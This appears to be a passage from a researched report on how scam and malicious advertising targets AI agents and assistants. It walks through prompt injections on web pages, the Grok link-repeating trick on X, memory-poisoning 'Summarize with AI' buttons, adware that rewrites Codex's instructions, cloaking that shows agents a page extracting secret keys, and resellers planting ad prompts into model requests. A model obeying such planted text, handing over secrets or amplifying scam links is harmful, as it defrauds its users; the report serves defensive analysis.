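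Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, with each page in four formats. They asked the models to summarise the pages, and the models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. In six cases, a model recognised the injection and still followed it.

The format made a large difference. Small models followed the injected instructions 8% of the time when they received plain text. A page's code contains signs that a passage is invisible, which are lost when software extracts only the words. An ad reviewer that relies on extracted text would miss them too, which is another reason to also give it a screenshot. The experiment did not include agents that could click or pay, so it provides little evidence of how often an injection would cost somebody money.

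We can learn little about paid ads from either scan. Common Crawl saves a page's code, but an auctioned ad usually loads only when a browser runs that code, so an injection inside a banner would be missing from the archive. Khodayari and colleagues point out that the archive would also lack any injection that a server shows only to AI agents. Ad platforms are better placed to look for injections in ads. We would learn more about advertising by searching the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed in 2025, and their landing pages, than by scanning the web again.

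### Whether shared wording means organised crime

Forcepoint, a security company, published ten live examples in the same week as Google's post. Sewani argues in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that attackers on several domains were using the same templates, which would suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". The evidence is thin, because Sewani draws the conclusion from one hidden paragraph on one site and names no other site with the same text.

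Khodayari and colleagues give much better evidence that people reuse wording, finding that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. But the most common template, which appeared on 373 hosts, was only a request for the model to give random numbers. Site owners can copy a joke or a defence against scrapers from each other without belonging to any organisation.

Some of Sewani's ten examples seem to be jokes or defences of this kind. One asks for a poem about corn, and another is meant to fill summaries with the word "cows". Others are more threatening, including one that asks for a secret key. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two companies' reports and concludes that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. A site with the $5,000 PayPal request appears on both Forcepoint's list and Unit 42's earlier one, so adding the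 companies' finds together would count some cases twice.

### How Grok repeated forbidden links

In September 2025, scammers used paid posts on the social network X to spread links with the help of Grok, X's AI assistant. X did not allow links in paid posts. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) explains how the scammers got around this rule.

1. They promoted a video post, with adult content as bait, and put a link in the small "From:" field below the video. X apparently did not scan that field.
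2. They replied to the post and asked Grok where the video came from.
3. Grok found the link in the field and posted it as a public answer under the promoted post.

Nati Tal of the security company Guardio reported the trick and called it "Grokking". The links led through disreputable ad networks to fake CAPTCHA tests, malware that steals information, and other scams. Within a few days, Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this. Each had published hundreds or thousands of similar posts, typically until X suspended it. Tal said that Grok had repeated a link under a post with millions of views. This was a working campaign in bought ads, unlike the finds on web pages, but the numbers of posts and views do not show how many people clicked or lost anything.

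Grok received an ordinary question, with no hidden instruction, and answered it correctly. The attack worked because Grok read a part of the post that X's ad check did not. According to ForkLog, X would have blocked the same link in the main text. Grok's answer also made the link look more trustworthy, because it came from X's own assistant.

ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* reported that fixes were under way. It recommended that X scan every field of a post and filter the links in Grok's answers. The filter would be useful even if X scanned every field, since Grok could pick up a bad link from somewhere other than an ad.

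### Buttons, emails and agents that insert ads

Legitimate businesses have also tried to influence AI assistants. In February 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Online Advertising*, Microsoft described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that, when clicked, also sent the visitor's assistant a hidden request to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If the assistant saved that request in its memory, the request could affect answers long after the visitor had left the site. The company gets something like an ad without buying ad space, so no ad platform reviews the request.

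More clearly criminal attempts followed. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. If they start selling these tools, as others sold exploit kits and cloaking packages, buyers will need much less skill to carry out attacks.

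Attackers have also added prompt injection to older methods such as phishing. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails found by the security company Barracuda that tried to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. A scam ad could do the same, with a false offer for people and hidden text for agents, so the attacker would not need to know in advance whether a person or an agent would read it.

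In November, researchers described software that makes an agent show ads. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) names this behaviour after adware, older software that puts unwanted ads on a computer. The example is Haiou, a package for removing restrictions from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Drimel (2026), in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, explains that Haiou also changes Codex's trusted instructions so that the agent advertises another company's AI service.

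The change persists, and a scanner that looks for malicious programs may miss it because it is written as ordinary sentences in prompts and configuration files. Teaching the agent to distrust web pages would not help either, because these sentences are among the instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

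## 2025 to 2026: telling AI agents apart from people

An attacker who plants instructions on a web page usually has to hide them from human visitors. If the server can recognise AI agents, it can instead put the instructions on a page that only agents receive. Honest site owners also want to recognise agents, so they can admit some and block others. Ad sellers need to know whether a person or an agent saw an ad, because advertisers pay to reach people.

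Mistaking a person for an AI agent does less harm to an attacker than to a shop or an ad seller. A shop that blocks a customer as a suspected agent may lose a sale, and an ad seller that makes the same mistake may lose a payment. An attacker who sends a person a page with invisible instructions loses little, because the person sees only an ordinary page.

### Pages that only agents receive

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, September 2025) described cloaking in reverse. The server shows the malicious page only to visitors it identifies as agents, and shows a harmless page to people, known security crawlers and any visitor it cannot identify.

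Websites can detect AI agents in several ways. Many agents run on browser automation software, which often sets a marker that any page can read. Others connect from cloud addresses or fill in a whole form at once. Some companies publish details of their agents' traffic to help honest sites, but Zychlinski points out that this also makes the agents easier for attackers to find. An attacker might also work out which model runs an agent from its answers to certain questions, which would be useful because some models resist malicious ads far better than others.

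Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, tested the idea on an internal website with a page of documentation for programmers. When the server detected an agent, it requested authentication with a secret key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski tested the coding agent Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack worked with all three.

The test showed that a server could single out an agent and obtain a secret from it. But Zychlinski doesn't report how many runs the test included or how often the server mistook people for agents. The test also involved no ads, and Cursor could run commands on the user's computer, which many shopping agents cannot do. All three models now have successors. Zychlinski suggests crawling the web on a large scale to learn whether real sites already treat agents this way.

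### How reliably a site can recognise an agent

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, measured recognition more carefully. They built a seven-page site with a small task on each page, such as submitting an email address or finding a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel. Six agents went through the site 30 times each. Three were open-source programs (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern), and the others were the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three conventional web crawlers also visited.

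A learning program then tried to name each visitor from four kinds of signals.

| Signal | Example | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Pauses between requests | 85.7% |
| Encryption set-up | The order in which the browser lists its encryption methods | 76.7% |
| Request headers | The browser's description of itself | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | Mouse movements and key presses | 100% |

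Combining all four signals also gave a score of 100%. Both 100% scores cover only agents and people, because the crawlers ran no scripts and left no record of behaviour.

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT set up their connections and described their browsers in almost the same way, so those signals could not reliably tell them apart, but their mouse movements and typing could. Skyvern was easy to spot because it filled in forms without pressing any keys.

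Some of this success probably came from the test's design. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the signals included which pages each visitor had opened. An ordinary shop has no fixed list of pages for an agent to skip.

The comparison with people was also narrow. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them use the researchers' laptop, so the program could have learned to recognise that laptop. When the team removed the signals most closely tied to a particular machine, the program still recognised people well from their request headers. But the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents all used headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window, and their headers revealed this. An agent in its user's ordinary browser would normally send the same headers as the user.

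Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*, a trade-press article written soon after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, describes the latest AI browsers as indistinguishable from people in site logs. Detection based on behaviour could still score perfectly, because ordinary logs record requests but not mouse movements. To see the difference, a site has to run a script that records each visitor's behaviour.

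Thirty people are too few to show that mistakes would be rare. Even if the program made no errors in 30 sessions, it could still mistake nearly 10% of people for agents. *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are* (Rijo, 2026) gives a ratio of one AI crawler visit to every 31 human visits. If agents visited a shop at that rate, a program with a 10% error rate would wrongly flag about three customers for every agent.

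Kang and colleagues tested only browsers based on Chrome, and they did not test later versions of the agents or agents that deliberately imitated people. They expect accuracy to fall as agents change, unless somebody keeps retraining the program.

A cloaking server must also answer the first request before the visitor has moved a mouse. After three requests, the combined signals scored more than 60% on a measure that counts both missed visitors and false identifications. Kang and colleagues suggest that a site owner could first show a page with nothing sensitive on it, then decide what to show next once more signals have arrived. A criminal could do the same with a harmless welcome page.

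### Three visitors and two filters

Three visitors might follow the ad for the fake Lisbon booking site described earlier. The first is an agent in a cloud data centre, the second is an agent working in its user's own browser at home, and the third is an AI ad reviewer that the ad platform runs from its own data centre.

The criminal could use a filter that avoids machines, like the one 1Campaign sells, or a filter that looks for agents, as Zychlinski describes. The table shows the page each visitor would probably receive.

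| Visitor | Filter that avoids machines | Filter that looks for agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent in a data centre | Harmless page | Page made for agents |
| Agent in its user's browser | Scam made for people | Harmless page, unless its behaviour reveals it |
| AI ad reviewer | Harmless page | Harmless page if the filter recognises the reviewer, otherwise perhaps the page made for agents |

Moving an agent from the cloud to the user's browser therefore replaces one risk with another. A criminal who combined the two filters could attack agents in both places by showing the scam to visitors that looked like people and the special page to visitors that looked like agents.

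The criminal's main difficulty is telling the ad platform's reviewer apart from a shopping agent, because a browser that a language model controls from a data centre looks much the same whether the model is shopping or checking ads. If the criminal mistakes the reviewer for a shopping agent, the platform sees the attack. A platform could encourage this mistake by making its reviewer resemble a popular shopping agent, but this gets harder if the real agents can prove who they are.

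### How an agent signs its requests

Sites have traditionally recognised honest bots by their network addresses and the browser description they send. But anyone can copy a description, and cloud companies share addresses between customers and reassign them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a more reliable method, usually known as Web Bot Auth. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, and Sandor Major works at Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, adopted the document in September 2026, and it is still a draft.

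1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign its request to a site. The request also contains the signature's expiry time and the address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key, unless it already has it, and checks the signature.
4. If the check succeeds, the site knows that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. It can then admit, limit or block that agent.

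The signature covers at least the domain of the site the agent is visiting, so a scam site can't reuse a signature it receives to pose as the agent at a bank. But unless the agent signs more details, someone who intercepts the request could reuse the signature on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute. If someone steals a key, the company can only remove the public half from its list, and sites that have stored a copy will accept the stolen key until they next update.

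OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests. Google signs some of its agent's requests, but calls the system experimental and advises sites to keep relying mainly on address checks. Meta's Muse agent began signing around 12 October 2026, but *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that few of the agent's requests were signed by the end of that month. A site that blocked every unsigned agent would still turn away many legitimate ones.

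In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build their agent payment schemes, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, on the same foundation. Signatures can help a shop recognise a genuine shopping agent before accepting a payment, but they don't identify the shop to the agent. A fake ALDI shop could therefore receive a valid signature from an agent and still steal from it.

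Meunier and Major make clear that a valid signature also does not prove that the agent is well behaved or that its user approved the request. Reyzelman (2026) similarly argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that, however agents are identified, a site can learn who is making a request without learning whether to allow it.

One company's agent may also act for millions of users. If one of them abuses a shop's site, the shop may have to either tolerate the abuse or block everyone who uses that agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats this loss of information about the user as a central problem. One remedy is a hashed user ID, a scrambled identifier that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026).

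Sites still need protection from agents that don't sign. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that software clicking through a site may look like an ordinary logged-in customer. Loosemore recommends protecting important actions, whoever seems to be performing them, with measures such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the action. These measures would also limit the damage if an attacker took over an agent with a valid signature.

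### What a signature tells a hostile site

Any site can check a signature, because the key needed to check it is public and the standard requires no earlier relationship between the site and the agent. A site can also ask an unsigned visitor to sign. A criminal's server could therefore recognize a particular company's agent by its signature, without studying mouse movements, and send it a page made for that agent.

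Signatures would also help the criminal avoid reviewers. A security company can imitate an agent's browser and rent a server from the same cloud provider, but it cannot forge OpenAI's signature. If the criminal's server attacked only visitors with that signature, an outside reviewer would see only the harmless page. OpenAI could still investigate by loading the page with and without its signature and comparing the results, much as Invernizzi and colleagues compared different browsers in 2016. Some honest sites would also show differences, because they give agents a simpler page.

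People who want to protect agents and people who want to protect websites therefore give conflicting advice. Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their browser details to blend in with human visitors. Toshit Panigrahi, whose company TollBit helps publishers charge AI bots for access, told Digiday that the only real solution is to require automated visitors to identify themselves. In September 2026, 300 publishing executives took to Washington a bill that would require AI scraping bots to do this.

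As a compromise, an agent could browse without a signature and sign only for sites it has reason to trust, such as a shop its user has named. The draft standard permits this because it lets the agent decide whether to sign. But unsigned browsing may get the agent blocked, and a trusted site can still carry a malicious ad. The agent's browser sends a separate request to the ad's server, so the agent's software would also have to decide whether to sign that request.

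### Whether an agent counts as an audience

The Media Rating Council's rules excluded views not made by a person long before shopping agents existed, but they do not settle how to treat views by an agent that a person has sent. In July 2026, the council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) listed "human-involved" exposure of agents to ads among the grey areas of invalid traffic. It placed AI crawlers that declare themselves in the general category of invalid traffic, along with other bots that routine filters can find.

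The council had expected to complete new AI standards in phases during 2026 and early 2027. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the council now plans to publish the first draft for comment in the first quarter of 2027 and the second by mid-2027. The new standards cover invalid traffic, among other subjects.

Meanwhile, measurement companies apply the old categories. Digiday found that Integral Ad Science (IAS) and DoubleVerify, two of the largest, counted agents' visits as general invalid traffic. IAS said this classification was not an accusation of fraud and meant that advertisers did not pay for the views. The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) also distinguishes invalid traffic from fraud, because fraud implies an intention that a measurement company often can't establish.

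Some advertisers don't make the distinction. After IAS reported a rise in invalid traffic on the news site Salon, a mid-sized buyer stopped all its advertising there. Justin Wohl, a contractor for Salon, blamed the rise on visits by AI agents and pointed out that many of the site's readers were human. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages ads for many publishers, had looked for the same problem and found too little of this traffic to worry about.

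Mark Zagorski of DoubleVerify has argued that the industry should separate wasteful or fraudulent bots from trusted agents that act for real people. DoubleVerify could sell measurements of trusted agents, but the argument has some merit, because an agent that reads a hotel's ad and books a room is worth more to the hotel than a person who scrolls past the ad.

How an ad view is classified also depends on where the agent runs. An agent in a data centre will often match a measurement company's lists, so the advertiser won't pay for its view. The same agent in its user's browser will probably pass as a person, and the advertiser will pay. The Media Rating Council's *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (2024) warns that such lists may work less well as browsers reveal less about their users.

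The rules class an ad view as unknown when it doesn't provide enough information to decide whether it is valid. In the council's example, reported by PPC Land, 85 of 100 ad views provide enough information and the other 15 are unknown. The measurement company must not assume that those 15 are valid. But an agent running on a home computer would seldom be classed as unknown, because its browser provides plenty of information, and nearly all of it points to a person.

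### An unpaid click still opens the page

Removing an agent's visit from the advertiser's bill doesn't protect the agent if the filter runs after the visit. According to Google's description of how it measures clicks, it records each ad click and sends the browser on towards the landing page, and automated systems later remove clicks by robots and other invalid activity from the logs.

Suppose an agent in a data centre clicks the ad for the fake Lisbon hotel, receives the page made for agents and enters its user's card number. Google's filter might later identify the click as non-human and remove the advertiser's charge for it. The criminal would then have the card number without having paid for the click.

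Ad views have the same problem. The banner's words may already have reached the model by the time a measurement company rejects the view. The rejected view can then disappear from the advertiser's reports. If a platform used the same filtered figures to judge how far a scam had spread, it would leave out the agents that had read the ad.

A filter that acts before the ad auction could prevent this, because an exchange that recognises an agent can decline to show it an ad. Existing filters miss many bots, however. According to Adalytics, one measurement company's tool labelled as human 17% of page views by declared bots and 77% of page views by a bot that did not declare itself. An agent in its user's browser would be even harder to detect, and it may have access to the user's accounts and payment card.

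## 2026: advertising inside AI assistants and the labels on it

The ads discussed so far appear on web pages that an AI agent might visit. OpenAI now also sells ads inside ChatGPT, where a language model helps choose the ad and a person reads it. According to OpenAI's user guide *Ads in ChatGPT*, testing began in the United States on 9 February 2026. Ads may appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on the more expensive plans or for users OpenAI believes are under 18.

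At first, only large companies could afford to advertise. The minimum spend was $200,000 to $250,000 in February and $50,000 in April, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads Manager gets daily budgets, geo targeting and dynamic CTAs* (2026). These minimums probably kept out most scammers. On 5 May, OpenAI dropped the minimum and let any American business buy ads through a self-service website. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports tens of thousands of advertisers and revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August.

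### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes what the ad system does when a user asks ChatGPT to help plan, say, a weekend in Lisbon.

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses them to find possible ads.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
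3. Filters remove ads that break the rules, don't fit the advertiser's targeting, exceed its budget or duplicate another ad.
4. An auction, not the model, decides which ad appears and what it costs.
5. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

The ad appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a neutral introduction by another model.

OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" but doesn't give the formula. In a common version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's total. If one hotel bids $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.4, its total is 2. A second hotel that bids $4 with a score of 0.8 has a total of 3.2, so it wins and pays $2.50 a click, because 2.50 times 0.8 is 2.

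An auction like this gives a discount to any ad that seems relevant, including a dishonest one. OpenAI judges relevance partly from the ad's text, its landing page and "context hints", in which the advertiser describes suitable conversations. The advertiser writes all three, so a scammer could tailor them to the system. Meta's penalty bids, by contrast, made suspected scammers pay more.

### How far the ads are from the answers

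OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that the ad system runs separately from the chat model. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ads shown with its answers, but the ad system can read the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies.

This arrangement protects the chat model well from hidden instructions in ads, because the model does not normally read the ads. The exception is a menu option called "Ask ChatGPT", which shares an ad with the model so that the user can ask about it. The model then reads the advertiser's words, so its answer depends on how well it resists manipulation, although OpenAI says advertisers do not influence these answers. ChatGPT may also refer back to that conversation in later chats if the user has turned that feature on.

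Outsiders cannot inspect the separation between ads and answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that however clearly OpenAI labels its ads, users cannot tell whether it has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product. Researchers could test part of this by asking the same questions many times on accounts with and without ads, but they would miss any bias that OpenAI had built into the model for everybody.

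### What advertisers can target

Besides using context hints, advertisers can target ads by US state, media market or ZIP code, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Ads Manager Updates & Ads Tests* (2026). They can also upload phone numbers or email addresses and show ads to the people who use them. In *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026), Cox says this is normal in advertising but doubts that many ChatGPT users know about it.

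OpenAI promises never to give advertisers a user's chats, name, email address or IP address. The promise does little to protect someone whose phone number the advertiser already has. If OpenAI accepted very short lists of phone numbers for ad targeting, a scammer could write an ad for one person, and a click would confirm that the person had seen it.

A ChatGPT ad consists of a name, a logo, a headline, a description, an image and a link, with no place for the advertiser's own code. This should rule out drive-by downloads and forced redirects from the ad itself, so a spyware company would find these ads less useful than the ones Discover-Tech bought through exchanges. Clicking the ad takes the user to an ordinary website, where a scammer can still use cloaking or an exploit kit.

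### How OpenAI checks ads

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) describes checks at three points. OpenAI assesses the advertiser when it signs up, which may include verifying its identity. Language models and other software then review the ad's text, images and landing page before the ad can run, and refer some cases to human reviewers. Finally, the system decides whether a conversation is suitable for ads. Afterwards, OpenAI monitors ads and takes reports from users.

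The rules cover many of the older tricks. Advertisers may not impersonate a brand, imitate ChatGPT's interface, use deceptive redirects or hide forbidden content from reviewers. An ad may not lead straight to a messaging chat, where scammers often continue a conversation that the platform can't monitor. Financial advertisers need OpenAI's approval, which should exclude many investment scams. But household goods are among the main permitted categories, so the category limits alone would not exclude a fake ALDI shop selling televisions.

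OpenAI's review crawlers open landing pages with the advertiser's tracking codes attached, so some advertisers' statistics count the crawlers as paid visitors. This may help a little against cloaking, since a filter that checked only for those codes would also treat the crawler as a paid visitor. A filter that checks network addresses could still recognise it.

Two features from autumn 2026 make advance review harder. In September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These are business-sponsored AI agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. A reviewer can examine an agent's instructions and try some questions, but can't read every answer before users do. In October, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026), OpenAI introduced a feature that lets it change an ad's headline, translate its text or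 adjust its destination address. If a changed headline makes a false promise, it may be unclear whether the advertiser or OpenAI is to blame.

Ads are also passing through more companies between the advertiser and the user. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can bid and upload ads through two outside ad companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes earlier partnerships, including one with Criteo, which has 17,000 advertisers. OpenAI can review every ad that arrives through these companies, but it may know less about who is paying.

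### Eight versions of the rules

OpenAI published its ad policies in March 2026 and had updated them seven times by late November.

| Month | Main change |
| --- | --- |
| April | Stopped automatically excluding ads from conversations about medical, legal or financial advice |
| May | Explained how OpenAI reviews ads |
| July | Added a section of rules for advertisers and clarified which health and financial ads it accepts |
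| August | Clarified the limits on housing and job ads, then allowed legal services in the US |
| September | Clarified OpenAI's right to refuse ads that conflict with its principles, business interests or competitive position |
| November | Gave more detail on placement and on the rules for advertisers |

April's change matters most for scams, because people who want advice about debts or an illness are attractive targets. OpenAI still excludes conversations where someone reveals a sensitive health condition or serious financial hardship, so the software has to distinguish a general question about mortgages from one from someone about to lose their home.

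The section on advertisers appeared in July, about two months after OpenAI opened the system to every American business. OpenAI may have applied similar rules privately before then. Frequent updates are understandable for a new product, but they make it hard for outsiders to know which rules applied when a particular ad ran.

### No confirmed malicious ad

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious ad in ChatGPT's own ad system. Criminals have advertised fake versions of ChatGPT on Google, but those ads don't count because they went through Google's review and appeared in its search results.

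The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that there hasn't been one. OpenAI's policies cover the possibility that a forbidden ad will run, but include no figures on how often this has happened. ChatGPT's ads appear in private conversations, so a researcher can't find them by visiting a list of websites. The AdLens team found hundreds of deceptive ads on Google mainly because it could search a public archive.

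Outsiders have nevertheless found signs that the system makes mistakes. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that about 14% of the ads in one dataset had no connection to the user's prompt. The share was above 50% in some categories, including news and politics, although OpenAI tells users that ads cannot appear near politics. Some of those conversations may have been about news other than politics, and an irrelevant ad is not a scam. But OpenAI's software often seems to misjudge whether an ad fits a conversation, and the company relies on similar judgements to keep ads away from vulnerable people.

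### Labels that people miss

OpenAI labels its ads so that users can tell them from answers. A label works only if readers notice and understand it, and they often don't. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 9% of people recognised advertorials, which are ads written to look like news articles.

Their own study measured how common deceptive advertorials are. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the researchers repeatedly visited 450 news websites from two EU countries and the United States and followed 186,124 ad links. They counted a page as a problematic advertorial only if it was structured like an advertorial and outside security services flagged its domain as suspicious.

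From each of the three locations, just over a third of the 450 news sites carried ads for such pages. Across all three, 193 sites did, including The Guardian, Euronews and CNN. The real number is probably higher, because a manual check of 731 pages found that the detector missed 40% of the advertorials and raised no false alarms. The advertorials belonged to outside companies and opened when somebody clicked an ad. The news organisations had not written or hosted them.

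Many of the pages carried disclaimers saying they were ads, but their operators put these in small or pale print, often at the bottom, and in more complicated language than the rest of the page. The detector searched for 103 typical phrases from these disclaimers, in seven languages. Two human reviewers who knew what to look for also relied on the disclaimers, and they agreed on 97.7% of the 1,000 ads they judged. People who looked for the information could therefore often find it, but the design discouraged them from looking.

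An AI agent that reads a page's text isn't affected by the size or colour of the print, so it may pick up a disclaimer that a person would miss. But some sites mark an ad only with a coloured box or a picture of the word "Ad", which may not appear in the accessibility tree, so the agent can miss a label that a person would see. Papadogiannakis and colleagues mention research in which advertorials deceived visually impaired people, many of whom use screen readers that depend on the same tree.

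Advertising law judges a label by its effect on people. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices forbid paid editorial content unless the text, images or sounds make the payment clear to the consumer. The British advertising regulator wants the label "upfront, in a prominent and easily noticeable place", and the Australian regulator does not accept a disclaimer in fine print as an excuse. A picture of the word "Ad" could satisfy the European rule without appearing in anything an agent reads.

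### How shopping agents respond to a sponsored tag

If an agent does read the label, it may be less likely to choose the product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They built a mock online shop and asked agents based on several companies' models to choose products from a page of results. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews, and whether it had a "sponsored" tag or an endorsement from the shop.

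Sponsored products may differ from others in price or quality, but here the same product appeared at random with or without a tag, so any difference in how often agents chose it must come from the tag or from chance. The agents chose a product less often when it had a sponsored tag and more often when it had the shop's endorsement. Position also had a strong effect. All the agents favoured the top row, but different models preferred different columns.

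The hotel experiment by Stöckl and Nitu can't show whether a label had the same effect, because every version of its site had one.

An agent that is less likely to buy sponsored products gives sellers a reason to hide the sponsorship. Suppose an agent buys a product in 8% of searches when it has a "sponsored" tag and in 10% when it doesn't. A seller who removed the tag would sell 25% more. An agent that trusts endorsements also gives sellers a reason to deceive it, since a fake shop can label any product "our top pick". The shop in the experiment was designed to be honest.

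### A label written for machines

A standard label in the page's code could avoid some of these problems. It would mean the same thing in every language and would not depend on colour or position. The agent's software could find it before the model read the page, then remove the ad or tell the model that somebody had paid for the text. Papadogiannakis and colleagues would not have needed 103 phrases if every advertorial had carried such a label in its code.

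A similar label already exists for links. Since 2019, Google has asked website owners to mark paid links as "sponsored" in the page code, so that its search engine can avoid treating them as genuine recommendations. But many people buy links to rise in the search results. Marking those links would defeat that purpose, so the buyers and sellers have a strong reason to leave the label out.

The same would happen with labels for agents if advertisers had to apply them. It would be better for the company that delivers or publishes the ad to do it. An ad exchange knows that everything it delivers is an ad, a shop knows which listings are sponsored, and a newspaper knows which articles it was paid to run. All three could add the label automatically and would risk their reputations by leaving it out. Their labels would not cover the advertorials in the 2026 study, because an outside company controls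 the page that opens after the click.

Even honest platforms apply labels unevenly, as Google did with its promised labels for unofficial visa services. An agent should therefore treat a label as good evidence that content is an ad, but not treat a missing label as evidence that the content is independent.

Dishonest sites could also misuse the mark. If agents skipped everything marked as an ad, a site could mark the sentence that says a deposit is non-refundable. People would still see it, but the agent would pay without reading it. Software could reduce this risk by trusting only marks from a known ad company, or by telling the model which text is marked instead of deleting it.

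### Ads that intermediaries add to answers

Labels don't help when someone between the model and the user secretly adds an ad to the answer. In *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents*, Guo, Tang and Huang (2025) describe two ways to do this. They noticed the problem after seeing criminals distribute altered models that sent people to gambling websites.

One way is through a reseller, a service that sells cheap access to several companies' models. The reseller passes each question to a model and returns the answer. A dishonest reseller, or somebody who has broken into an honest one, can add material to the question so that the model recommends a certain website. The material arrives as part of the user's own request, so the model has little basis for treating it as suspect. Either one can also edit the answer before the user sees it.

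The other way uses models that anyone may download and modify. An attacker trains a popular one further on examples that contain ads, then publishes the altered copy. People who install it may never notice the change, because the copy answers most questions normally.

Guo and colleagues demonstrated the reseller attack on Google's Gemini 2.5. When the request contained planted material, the model recommended a gambling website as investment advice and named Tokyo as the capital of Australia. They show only six questions and give no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often. An obviously false answer is also easier to notice than a slightly biased hotel recommendation.

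The victims include the company whose model the reseller uses. A user who sees a scam in an answer from "ChatGPT" will probably blame OpenAI, even though OpenAI neither sold nor reviewed the ad. The reseller has no reason to label the ad, which is more persuasive if it looks like the model's own advice.

As a defence, Guo and colleagues propose a prompt instructing the model to check its input for planted material. This could help if the attacker can only add text, but not if an intermediary deletes the prompt or changes the answer afterwards. Users can avoid the reseller by using the model company's own service. The company could also sign each answer together with the question it received, much as some agents now sign their web requests, so that the user's software could detect a change to either. Users who download a model can compare the file with the original developer's published copy,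 though this only works if they wanted the unmodified version.

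## 2025 to 2026: protections built into agents, compared with ad blocking and sandboxing

Users can avoid a dishonest reseller by going directly to a model's developer, but an agent that browses the web reads pages the developer does not control. Developers expect some attacks to come through ads on those pages. In November 2025, Anthropic listed advertisements among the places where a browsing agent might encounter malicious instructions. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google's automated tests of its agent prioritize attacks that could reach many people, including those delivered through ads.

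### Limits on which sites an agent may use

Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's pages, a rule called the same-origin policy. An agent can undermine this rule by reading one site and typing what it read into another, as a person could. Chrome's design therefore gives each task two lists of sites, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a room on hotelsite.example. A component that Parker calls a gating function decides which sites the task needs and approves the hotel site. The page's banner ad is in a frame from adserver.example, which the task does not need, so Chrome leaves the frame out of what it sends to the model. The gating function does not read web pages, so an ad cannot cause it to approve another site.

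A sandboxed frame restricts an ad's code but displays its words. Chrome's lists do roughly the opposite, keeping the words from the model while the ad still loads and runs. An ad that exploits a browser flaw could still attack the computer. The advertiser might also pay for a view of an ad that no person or model read.

The lists cannot remove a sponsored listing that is part of the hotel site's own page. Chrome also started with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

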